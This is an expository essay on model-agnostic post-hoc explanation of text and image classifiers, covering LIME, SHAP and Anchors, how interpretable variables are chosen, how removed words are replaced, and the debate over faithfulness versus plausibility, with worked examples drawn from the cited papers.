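# Model-agnostic explanation of text and deep-network classifiers when the variables are not obvious

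## What a post-hoc explanation of a classifier is

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a prediction of a machine-learning model, here a classifier, after training and without changing the model. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a text, a photograph or a row of a table, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. An explanation usually deals with one class at a time, so f(x) can stand for the probability of that class. An explanation method is model-agnostic if it uses only the inputs and outputs of f. The user can submit any input and read the probability, but does not need to know how f computes it.

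The standard example for text is sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of post-hoc explanation methods for language, illustrates it with three sentences from film reviews. The example classifier gives a probability of 0.91 to "positive" for "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", and 0.95 to "negative" for "we never feel anything for these characters". But it wrongly gives only 0.18 to "negative" for "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Perhaps "handsome" outweighed "unfulfilling", or perhaps "suspense" caused the error. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to find out which, since the probability alone does not show it.

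One could avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued that this fails for sentiment classification because the vocabulary alone is too large for a short set of rules to be accurate, even before considering negation and other interactions between words. Cynthia Rudin prefers models that are interpretable by design because she considers their explanations more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that "interpretable by design" is a claim that someone has to verify before anyone relies on it. This seems right, but post-hoc explanations need the same verification.

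### Variables that nobody can read

A deep network computes on numbers that mean nothing to a reader. For text, these are mostly word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words and that the network or an earlier one has learned from data. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, trained a fairly small sentiment network on film reviews. It turns each word into 32 numbers, passes the sequence through a layer with 64 outputs, and uses those to compute one probability. A ten-word sentence therefore enters as 320 numbers. An explanation that the seventeenth number for "unfulfilling" lowered the probability could be correct, but it would not help a reader. The middle layer's 64 outputs, which are examples of activations, mean nothing to a reader either.

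Pixels are hard to interpret for a different reason. A colour photograph of 300 by 300 points is 270,000 numbers, three for each point. Each number has a clear meaning, such as the amount of red at a certain spot, but hardly any single number bears on whether the picture shows a dog.

The solution is to explain the prediction in variables other than the model's own. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) write x for the input as the model receives it, a list of d real numbers, and x′ for a second description of the same input, a list of d′ zeros and ones. Each entry of x′ records whether a certain word, or a certain patch of similar pixels, is present. These entries are interpretable variables, meaning quantities that a person can understand and use to state an explanation. An interpretable variable is a unit if it is a piece of the input, such as a word or a patch,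 and a concept if it is a property of the whole input, such as the politeness of a letter.

The work needed to produce this second description depends on the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated loan applications with ten named columns: age, sex, marital status, income, length of credit history, credit score, recent credit inquiries, late payments, share of available credit in use, and whether there is a cosigner. One applicant, "John", is 61 and married, earns about $66,000, and has a credit score of 761. The classifier uses these columns and a loan officer can read them, so x and x′ are practically the same.

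A loan application comes with readable variables in its columns, but a film review and a photograph do not. The review's words are readable, but the network receives embeddings, and somebody has to decide whether the variables should be words, phrases or sentences. For example, "not" and "bad" are two words but arguably one item of opinion. A photograph lacks even the spaces that separate words, so some procedure has to cut it into regions before there is anything to name.

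Named columns don't guarantee a readable explanation either when there are thousands of them. Readability also depends on who is reading and how much time they have. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

### How the methods work

Model-agnostic methods are described very differently but work in much the same way. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) divides them into four stages: sampling data, changing it (intervention), running the model on the changed data (prediction), and combining the predictions (aggregation). Every model-agnostic method is post-hoc because the prediction stage requires a trained model. Not every post-hoc method is model-agnostic, since some look inside the network. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 existing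 methods into one scheme with three choices: how to remove a variable, which model output to study, and how to summarise each variable's influence.

Both schemes start with the variables already in hand. For text and images there has to be a step before that, and for any material there ought to be a check at the end. That makes five steps:

1. Choose the interpretable variables.
2. Make perturbations, that is, changed copies of the input in which some of the variables are missing or different.
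3. Query the model on each copy and record the probability.
4. Summarise the answers, for instance as an attribution, a number for each variable that represents its share in the prediction.
5. Check whether the summary matches how the model behaves.

The sentence "This is not bad.", an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, illustrates these steps. The variables are its four words, and the perturbations are copies with words left out, such as "This is bad" and "This is not". They gave the sentence to two sentiment classifiers, a simple statistical model that counts single words and a neural network that uses sentence embeddings. They then summarised each model's predictions with LIME, which fits a weight to every word. For the neural network, both "not" and "bad" had positive weights because only the two together produce the favourable prediction.

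The fifth step is useful here because a list of separate weights cannot express that two words matter only in combination. Someone who saw a positive weight on "bad" might conclude that the network treats the word as praise. The quickest way to correct this is to query the model on "This is bad" and check its prediction.

Gradient methods instead compute how fast the output changes when each input number changes by an infinitesimal amount. They work back through the network's internal operations, so they need access to them. They give results for individual embedding entries or pixels, which someone must then add up into results for words or regions. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that for a numerical column such as income, two queries slightly above and below the actual value give a good approximation without this access. This doesn't work for a word such as "bad", which has no values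 slightly above and below it to query.

### The model, the world and the reader

People ask three things of an explanation, often without noticing that they differ. They want to know what the model responds to, what is true of the world, and whether the account convinces them. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, draw a similar division when they judge interpretations by predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance to an audience. (Relevance is not quite persuasion, since an account can convince people and be of no use to them.)

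An explanation of a model can differ from an explanation of the world, even when there are only a few variables. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed attributions with two versions of Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. The version that changes each variable independently of the others gave body mass index zero attribution, because the model doesn't use it. The version that accounts for the correlations in the data gave it a share, because body mass index is correlated with variables the model does use.

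Chen and colleagues consider both versions legitimate. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's particular model. Using real loan records, they set up to ten of each applicant's most important features to the average and measured the change in predicted risk of default. The ranking that was true to the model reduced the risk far more than the ranking that followed the correlations. A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a cancer drug has little interest in one particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, and the ranking that followed the correlations recovered more of the 40. They add that being true to the model is the better choice for most uses of explanation, where the aim is to explain the model itself. Explanations of text and image classifiers mostly have this aim.

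In practice, researchers confuse the two questions. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business papers that used LIME or SHAP, a widely used family of programs for computing Shapley values. They found that 42% drew conclusions about the data that the explanations could not support, and another 15% were worded ambiguously. In their simulated loan data, being married slightly raises the chance of a loan by construction. A neural network trained on the data reached 86% accuracy, yet SHAP gave being married a negative attribution for John, a simulated applicant.

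The wrong sign could have come from the network or from SHAP. The network may have learned a small negative effect of marriage, which the attribution described correctly, or it may have learned the right effect, which the attribution misdescribed. Comparing the attribution with the world can't show which happened. The distinction disappears only as the model approaches a perfect one, and no actual sentiment classifier is close to that. In that limit, according to *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Shapley values that respect the correlations in the data converge to an account of the data itself.

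With text, the gap between how a classifier decides and what makes a label correct can be even wider, and sometimes the purpose of an explanation is to find that gap. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and gets 94% of unseen messages right. They found that its predictions depend on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the "Atheism" class. The word is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in this collection but isn't a proper reason for it. The explanation is probably right about the classifier, even though it is absurd as an account of atheism, and it is very useful to know before deploying the classifier.

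Much later work has adopted Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does in reaching its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu which makes clear that a faithful explanation need not contain a correct argument about the task, because the model may not have used one.

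An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. A second program trained on explanations that people wrote can produce fluent reasons for a classifier's decisions that may have nothing to do with how the classifier made them. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending alongside a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

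They also hold that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Better performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. If a system highlighted random content words when the classifier was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would soon learn which predictions to trust and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the classifier's reasoning. The newsgroup case is consistent with this, because readers who recognised "Posting" as a bad reason were judging the classifier rather than the explanation, and they could do so only because the explanation was already reasonably faithful. A method tuned to please readers would have tended to pick out "God" or "church", which would have hidden the fault.

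Some researchers object to treating plausibility as a virtue at all. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes it as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation, and calls its pursuit an ethical issue. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) disputes the common belief that there is a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, and suggests that explanation methods can score well on both. However, it measured plausibility by agreement with explanations that the language model GPT-4 wrote in the role of an expert, which is at best indirect evidence of what convinces a person. Faithfulness and plausibility may well coincide on texts where the classifier uses the words a person would use.

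Explanations of sentiment classifiers are the most likely to look right even when they are wrong. Film reviews are full of words like "unfulfilling" that carry an opinion almost by themselves. Any fluent reader can find these words, so an explanation that highlights them will look right whether or not the classifier relied on them. Much of the evidence for model-agnostic explanation of text comes from sentiment tasks, and some of it covers only short sentences. Watson and colleagues demonstrated their method on film reviews using only sentences of ten words or fewer. The method tries every combination of words, which means 1,024 for ten words and over a billion for thirty. They conclude that post-hoc methods are unlikely to help much where nobody can reduce the data to a reasonably small set of intelligible variables.

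Jacovi and Goldberg likewise allow that a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. They want faithfulness measured as a matter of degree, separately for each model and task. On that view, a good result on film reviews does not by itself show that a method will be faithful on hospital records or scanned pages, where the variables are not obvious and most readers could not tell a sensible reason from a shortcut.

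## Choosing the variables in which to explain

A model-agnostic method that explains a prediction in readable variables has to translate in both directions. It first turns the input x into a short binary list x′, which is all ones because all the input's units are present. It then changes some of the ones to zeros and turns the changed list z′ back into a text or picture, because the classifier cannot take the list as input. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, write the first translation as a function IR and the second as its inverse, IR⁻¹. The user usually supplies both functions.

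If the units are words, the five-word review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" has the description x′ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Setting the second and fourth entries to zero gives z′ = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which converts back to "handsome unfulfilling drama". To convert it back, the program must have stored the order of the words, which Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, call the skeleton of the text. For a picture, it stores the location and original pixels of each region. The description is valid only for this input, since the third entry, which means "unfulfilling" here, would stand for some other word in another review.

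Five entries allow 2⁵ = 32 different lists, and therefore 32 texts. The method queries the classifier only on these texts, so it explains f(IR⁻¹(z′)), a function with 32 possible inputs, rather than f itself. Two classifiers that agree on the 32 texts will get the same explanation even if they disagree on every other text. For example, "unfulfilling but handsome suspense drama" isn't one of the 32, so the explanation will be the same whether or not that reordering changes the classifier's output. This is why Sokol and Flach write that the choice of variables "defines the question that the explanation answers".

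In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019) treat the choice of variables as one of three separable parts of any method that fits a surrogate, a simple model of the classifier's behaviour near one input. The other two are sampling perturbations and generating the explanation from the classifier's outputs. LIME is one combination of the three, and a user could replace its words with sentences, or its linear surrogate with a decision tree, without changing the other parts. However, the parts constrain one another. A program can sample new rows of a table first and translate them into readable variables later, but for text or images it has to sample in the readable variables, because random changes to characters or pixels would produce nonsense.

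Sokol and colleagues also want each list to correspond to exactly one input. Word lists for a text meet this condition, but LIME's treatment of tables doesn't. It replaces a numerical column with ranges, such as "between 2 and 7", and an entry of one for that range doesn't show whether the value was 4 or 6. LIME then draws a value from the range at random, so its explanations vary from run to run. Concepts such as politeness have the same problem, because there are many ways to make a letter less polite.

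Researchers often give this choice little thought. According to Sokol and Flach, they commonly either assume that the variables are given or reuse those of earlier work. By default, they split text at spaces, images along edges, and numerical columns into ranges that hold equal shares of the data. A program can do this for thousands of inputs without human help, whereas a good set of variables often depends on the user and the application.

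### Sepia pictures and ten-word texts

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledged the problem when they introduced LIME. They say that "a model that predicts sepia-toned images to be retro" cannot be explained by the presence or absence of image regions. They attribute this to the choice of variables and list separately the weakness that a linear surrogate may fit the classifier badly, so a more flexible surrogate would not help in the sepia case. Their claim is limited to particular sets of variables. A single variable for sepia tone, with a program that recolours the image to match the variable's value, would express the model's rule directly.

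LIME would still return a weight for every region of the sepia picture. If it fills a removed region with that region's average colour, as Sokol and Flach describe, the fill is also sepia, so every copy stays "retro" and every weight is close to zero. If it fills the region with neutral grey, the weights will presumably reflect how much brown each region contributes. A reader might not think of sepia after studying either set of weights.

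An invented text classifier illustrates the same point with exact numbers. Suppose it gives a certain ten-word text a probability of 1 of being positive if any eight or more of the words remain, and 0 otherwise. Shapley values divide the difference between the output for the full text and for no text, here 1 − 0 = 1, among the ten words. All ten words play the same part in the rule, so each gets 0.1.

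One can check this by adding the words one at a time in a random order. The output switches from 0 to 1 when the eighth word arrives, and each word has one chance in ten of being the eighth. The arithmetic is correct, but the ten equal numbers don't contain the rule. At least two other classifiers, with quite different rules, have the same attribution:

| Rule for the probability of "positive" | Value for each word | Output after removing one word | Output after removing three words |
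|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if at least eight words remain, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| The share of the ten words that remain | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 if all ten words remain, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A reader who takes the weights at face value will expect the results in the second row. They will wrongly expect removing one word to have a small effect on the actual classifier, and will badly underestimate the effect of removing three.

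In the length example, unlike the sepia example, the 1,024 possible copies of the ten-word text contain the evidence, because the 56 copies with eight or more words are all positive and none of the other 968 is. The summary can't state this pattern because it has no variable for the number of words. A method that lists sufficient sets, sets of words that preserve the prediction when kept, would do somewhat better. It would find that any eight words suffice, and a patient reader might guess the rule from the 45 sets of eight. With the sepia picture and average-colour filling, the copies never vary the property that matters, so no way of summarising them would help. The copies of the ten-word text have a similar gap. None is longer than ten words, so they can't show what the classifier does with twelve.

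### Word order, tone and omissions

Sentiment classifiers respond to word order, which lists of present and absent words cannot express. In *REX*, Liu and Zhang (2022) show this with a network that classifies "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. They explained both predictions with Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words sufficient for the prediction. It returned "never" and "fails" both times. Together, the two explanations imply that the same words guarantee both a positive and a negative prediction.

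Liu and Zhang address this by adding variables for position and leaving the rest of the method almost unchanged. The new variables record where a word stands, or how far apart two words are. The perturbations also have to change, so their program swaps neighbouring words as well as deleting and replacing them. The explanation for the first sentence is now that "fails" comes directly after "never", and for the second that "fails" comes at least two places after "never". For "Bob is not a bad boy", ordinary LIME gives both "not" and "bad" positive weights, as it did for "This is not bad". With the new variables, "not" and "bad" each get a negative weight on their own, and "not" preceding "bad" gets the highest positive weight.

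This raised the share of inputs to which an Anchors explanation applies from 5.1% to 12.3% on one sentiment network and from 5.7% to 14.2% on another. The explanations also became slightly more accurate on the inputs they covered. On a third network, which detects anomalies in heart recordings, coverage rose from 4.6% to 8.7%, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 93.5%.

Liu and Zhang let a variable relate at most two words, and in their experiments only neighbouring words could swap places. Shuffling the whole sentence would have slowed the method and made it harder to fit a simple explanation to the larger range of texts. So adding variables can repair a gap that somebody has noticed, but it makes the method somewhat slower and the explanation less simple.

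Tone is harder to capture than word order. In the invented review "What a triumph. I only checked my watch nine times", a good classifier will treat "triumph" as part of a complaint. An attribution may correctly give the word a negative weight, but it leaves the reader to infer the sarcasm, because the variables are words and sarcasm is a property of the whole text. Testing for sarcasm directly would require a sincere version of the review with the same content, which deleting words doesn't produce.

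Omissions are even harder to represent. A classifier trained on hiring decisions might well learn that a letter of reference is bad if it praises only the applicant's punctuality. But x′ has entries only for words that are present, so it has none for the missing praise of the applicant's work, and a method that only removes words can't add that praise. Tables can represent some absences. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate a flu diagnosis with "no fatigue" as evidence against flu, which is possible because the patient's history includes an entry for fatigue. If a doctor's free-text note never mentions fatigue, x′ has no entry for it.

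### The claim that data need a short, intelligible description

Watson and colleagues think post-hoc methods are unlikely to help without "a reasonably low-dimensional, intelligible abstraction" of the data, for two reasons. First, trying every combination of variables, as their own method does, is often impractical. Second, an explanation that cites many factors would not help people anyway, so they consider the first limitation a merit. They cite a review that found near-unanimous agreement among philosophers and social scientists that, other things being equal, explanations with fewer causes are better. They also cite the old psychological finding that people struggle to hold more than seven items in short-term memory.

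Their example is a spam filter. They divided each email into nine segments rather than treating it as hundreds of words: the sender, the recipient, the subject line, any web addresses in the body, any email addresses in the body, and the first, second, second-to-last and last sentences. The paper's appendix also gives nine, although the main text gives ten. The difference matters little, since nine segments have 512 combinations and ten have 1,024. They then looked for the smallest changes that would make the filter accept a spam message. In one case, replacing the sender and the recipient was enough, as was replacing the sender and the first sentence. Such an answer is easy to understand and shows how a spammer might get past the filter.

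However, the example supports the claim less than it seems to, because the classifier was trained on the segments. Watson and colleagues lower-cased each segment, removed common words, and averaged the embeddings of the remaining words into a list of 50 numbers. The network learned from these lists and reached 98.3% accuracy. It therefore receives nothing from the middle of a long email and can't respond to word order within a segment. The nine variables suit this classifier because they are its inputs. A filter that takes the raw email as input might respond to a phrase in the fourth sentence or to the number of exclamation marks, neither of which the segments would capture.

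The claim also runs together three limits, on computation, on the reader, and on the available ways of finding variables. They have different remedies.

The limit on computation depends on the method. LIME queries the classifier on a sample of copies instead of trying every combination, and then keeps a fixed number of words. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, the sample was 5,000 copies, and with a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees this took under three seconds on a laptop. A sample can miss things that a full search would find. In *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020) instead reduce the number of variables first. They compute Shapley values for a small set of meaningful properties, which a program can learn from the data or the user can define. Their tests on image classifiers show that the approach can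 work for images, but not whether it works for text.

The limit on how many items a reader can take in is more general than Watson and colleagues suggest, and applies to the length of the explanation, not directly to the number of starting variables. They use nine segments, which is more than seven items, but their explanations are easy to follow because each mentions only two. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that results for many separate variables overwhelm the people who have to analyse them, and recommends grouping variables where meaningful groups exist.

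This weakness extends beyond post-hoc methods. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) conclude from their work on practical applications that models are "only as interpretable as their features". Even a regression, one of the simplest models, can be impossible to understand if its columns mean nothing to the user.

Models that are interpretable by design have the same need. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, build a network around k "interpretable basis concepts", h₁(x) to h_k(x), and require k to be small. In its basic form the prediction is a weighted sum,

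f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x),

where hᵢ(x) measures how far concept i is present and θᵢ(x) is its weight for this input. The concepts can come from experts. In images of tumours, for instance, doctors look at how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is, and none of these is a piece of the picture that one could cut out. Where no expert knowledge is available, the network can learn the concepts during training.

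Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose three criteria for learned concepts. The concepts should preserve the relevant information in the input, overlap little so that a few are enough to describe it, and be immediately understandable to a person. The last criterion is the most subjective. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the network represented one learned concept only by a set of typical examples, mostly sevens, and a person had to look at them and name the concept "diagonal strokes".

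Their network makes its prediction by combining the concepts, so the concepts must have some connection with the prediction, though not a complete one, since the weights θᵢ(x) come from the full input. The spam filter has the same advantage. Someone who explains an existing classifier post hoc has no such guarantee, and can choose a short, intelligible set of variables that has nothing to do with how the classifier works.

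### Finding the variables

The third limit, which seems to matter most for text, is whether anyone can find suitable variables for an existing classifier.

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) uses annotations that people had already added to the data as the variables in its experiments. The researchers tried several recent techniques for extracting variables automatically but judged none of them appropriate. Some of these techniques compress a picture into a short list of numbers, which do not necessarily correspond to anything a user would recognise.

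Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, measured how well automatic groupings match the categories that experts use. One of their tasks is to judge the politeness of messages between Wikipedia editors. Psychologists and linguists have listed words for categories such as gratitude and apology, and a group of words scores well if its words are on average close in meaning to one category. Single words scored highest, at 0.685, followed by two more elaborate ways of forming groups, at 0.677 and 0.668. Random groups scored 0.648, higher than phrases (0.635), sentences (0.611) and the whole message as one group (0.607).

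Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. For politeness, though, the ranking of words, phrases and sentences follows from how the score works. On average, a group's words are at least as close to their own best categories as they are to any single category. Splitting a message into smaller separate groups can therefore never lower the score, so the results don't show that an expert would rather read single words. They do suggest that cutting at punctuation is a poor way to recover expert categories, whose words may be scattered. In a comment about a dangerous stunt from a related emotion task, for example, one high-scoring group consists of "dangerous" and "die", which are in different sentences.

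Large language models have since made the search easier. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) uses one model to propose concepts for a text and another to rewrite the text so that it has some of the concepts and lacks others. The second model thus maps x′ back to an input. For a film review, the first model proposed four concepts that a professional reviewer might consider. On four collections of text, between 94.7% and 98.1% of the rewritten sentences met the request. LIME, Anchors and two other methods could use the concepts without changes to their core algorithms, and their explanations matched the classifiers better, by 56.8% on average over text, image and mixed tasks.

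This is evidence against reading Watson and colleagues' claim as a fixed limit of post-hoc methods, because the same algorithms did better once a program had found better variables for them. But the evidence has gaps. On the film reviews and news stories, the language model GPT-4o both proposed the concepts and checked the rewritten sentences. The check also covered only whether the requested concepts were present or absent, so a rewrite could pass it while changing other things that affect the classifier.

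Variables chosen because they make sense to people, such as the concepts a professional reviewer would use, are also likely to leave out shortcuts, which are often what the user needs to find. Asking for such concepts would probably not have revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", because no expert on religion would propose that word as a concept, whereas a plain word list, though crude, does include it.

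A user can test a set of variables without looking inside the classifier. If two inputs have the same description in those variables but the classifier gives them different outputs, no explanation in those variables can account for the difference. The user can shuffle the sentence to test a list of words, recolour the whole picture to test image regions, or change a sentence in the middle of an email to test its nine segments. A large change in the output means that a variable is missing. An unchanged output is only mildly reassuring, because the user may not have thought of the right thing to vary.

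## Removing parts of an input and what replaces them

The method has to query the classifier without some of the chosen variables, but an ordinary classifier needs a complete input. A loan model with ten columns needs ten values, and a text network processes whatever sequence of words it receives as a complete input. "Removing" a variable therefore means submitting a different complete input, and the explanation depends on which one.

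Covert and colleagues describe removal with a function that accepts any subset of the units. A common way to write it is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, R)],

where S is the set of units to keep, x_S is those units as they stand in the input, R is whatever fills the other places, and E is the average over the distribution from which the method draws R. This v is called the value function. If R is always the same filler, v(S) takes a single query. Otherwise the program draws many replacements and averages the outputs.

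Covert and colleagues require v(S) to equal f(x) when S contains every unit, and to depend only on the units in S. Some popular procedures fail the second requirement. Blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. When LIME removes a categorical value in a table, it draws the replacement from the other values. If marital status has only two values, removing "married" always replaces it with "single". The resulting weight measures the effect of being married rather than single, not the effect of knowing the applicant's marital status.

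*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after we specify what the input should be instead. For a word in a text, there are at least five possibilities.

### Five ways to remove a word

The table shows what might happen to "unfulfilling" in the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama".

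| Replacement | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | handsome but suspense drama | What is the output for the shorter text? |
| Unknown or mask token | handsome but ___ suspense drama | What is the output when a symbol stands for an unknown word? |
| Neutral word | handsome but ordinary suspense drama | How does "unfulfilling" compare with this particular word? |
| Word from another text | handsome but Tuesday suspense drama | How does it compare with the average word, whatever the context? |
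| Word from a language model | handsome but shallow suspense drama | How much does it add to what the other words already suggest? |

Deleting words is the simplest method, and LIME normally uses it for text. Deletion often breaks the grammar, and it always shortens the text and brings together words that were apart. A deletion that leaves the grammar intact can be just as misleading. Removing "not" from "This is not bad" leaves a fluent review with the opposite opinion, so the change in output reflects the reversed opinion rather than missing information.

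The choice between deleting and masking words matters even for the invented classifier that needs at least eight of a text's ten words. Deletion gave each word a Shapley value of 0.1, but if mask tokens count as words, masking never changes the output and every word gets zero. Both results are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the text.

A mask token is a symbol that language models such as BERT learn to replace with a suitable word during pretraining. Replacing a word with this token preserves the length of the text and the positions of the other words. But the classifier has usually been trained further on complete, labelled texts and may no longer treat the symbol as an unknown word. A user who can submit only ordinary text may also be unable to enter the symbol. One related technique replaces the word's embedding with zeros, and another makes the network's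 attention mechanism skip the word. Both need access to the network's internals, so they are not model-agnostic.

A filler word that is neutral in every context is hard to find. "Ordinary" is mild criticism in a film review, while a noun such as "plate" carries no opinion but makes the sentence nonsensical. In Covert and colleagues' terms, using a fixed filler means assuming that the missing word would always have been that filler.

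Replacing removed words with words from other texts avoids dependence on one filler but produces combinations that nobody would write. Taking all the replacements from a single text, rather than drawing each one separately, preserves the relations among them. A language model produces more natural sentences, but the explanation then partly depends on that model's predictions. After "handsome but", for example, it will mostly predict criticisms.

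### The dispute over marginal and conditional replacement

Marginal replacement draws new words without regard to the words that remain, while conditional replacement draws them from their distribution given the remaining words, which a language model can approximate. Suppose the classifier gives the full review a 0.8 probability of being negative. Replacing "unfulfilling" with random words might lower the average probability to 0.4, while replacing it with a language model's proposals might lower it only to 0.7. The drop is 0.4 with marginal replacement but 0.1 with conditional replacement, because "handsome but" already suggests a criticism.

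The two value functions agree only when the variables are mutually independent (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026), and words in a sentence almost never are.

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement with an example in which f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two variables are always equal. To put it in terms of words, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Los" and 0 otherwise, ignoring "Angeles". Half the texts in the data contain both words and the other half contain neither. For a text with both, the values are:

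| Words kept | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Los" | 1 | 1 |
| "Angeles" | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values average over both orders of adding the words. With marginal replacement, adding "Angeles" never changes anything, so it gets 0 and "Los" gets 1/2. With conditional replacement, adding "Angeles" first raises the value by 1/2, because "Los" always accompanies it, and adding it second changes nothing. "Angeles" therefore gets 1/4, the same as "Los", although the classifier ignores "Angeles".

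Janzing and colleagues argue that this misidentifies the causes. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the things those inputs represent. To find the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which is marginal replacement. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined v(S) with conditional replacement but used marginal replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal replacement should have been the definition, and they warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

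The usual objection to marginal replacement is that it relies on impossible inputs. In the example, it requires the output for texts that contain "Angeles" without "Los". This does no harm when the rule is known, but a trained network has had no such texts to learn from, so the average may include arbitrary outputs.

Covert and colleagues add an argument from probability. A classifier estimates the probability of a class given the whole input, so v(S) should estimate it given only the units in S. For a given data distribution, the laws of probability then allow only one v(S), the average of f over the conditional distribution of the missing units given those in S. Using a fixed filler, or drawing each missing unit separately at random, is consistent only with an imaginary distribution in which the units are independent.

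This argument assumes that the user wants v(S) to estimate the class well from partial information. Someone who wants to know which inputs a program uses need not accept this assumption. Chen and colleagues, who accept both versions, mention a case where crediting unused variables helps. If a lender leaves a sensitive attribute out of its model but uses columns correlated with it, conditional attributions can give the missing attribute some credit and so reveal the indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple analysis of correlations could also find it.

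The dispute continues in recent work. *shapr* (2025), which presents a program for conditional Shapley values, says that marginal values lead to misleading conclusions when variables are highly dependent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out both positions and mainly uses conditional replacement. In practice, the choice often depends on the software. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while shapr estimates conditional ones and can be slower. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found explanations clearest when the method drew each missing variable separately, even though this makes impossible combinations more common. This finding doesn't show whether those explanations are more faithful.

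For text classifiers, marginal replacement suits the usual aim of being true to the model. Conditional replacement could hide a shortcut. In the newsgroup messages, "Posting" and "Host" belong to the same standard header line, so if a program removed only "Posting", a good language model would probably put it back, and the classifier's output would hardly change. But marginal replacement inserts random words, which turn most sentences into nonsense, so it helps only if the classifier's outputs for nonsense are informative about its outputs for real texts.

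### Evidence that the altered texts are off-distribution

An input is off-distribution if it is unlike those the model trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa on two datasets, each with ten random seeds. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies or contradicts the second. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same words, so they attributed differences in accuracy to what replaced the words.

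The two best methods were replacing a word with the mask token and making the attention mechanism skip it. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting words was up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than skipping them. With BERT on film reviews, replacing words with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token. Averaging over words proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

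The last result is surprising if accuracy measures how natural the altered texts are, because a language model should produce the most natural ones. An ideal language model combined with an ideal classifier would give the best possible prediction from the remaining words, so at least one of the two was not ideal. The language model may have proposed fluent words that introduced opinions the original didn't contain, which would lower accuracy even though the texts looked normal. It was also a model of BERT's generation, and a current one would presumably do better. The comparison is more convincing for the other four methods, which add no new opinions.

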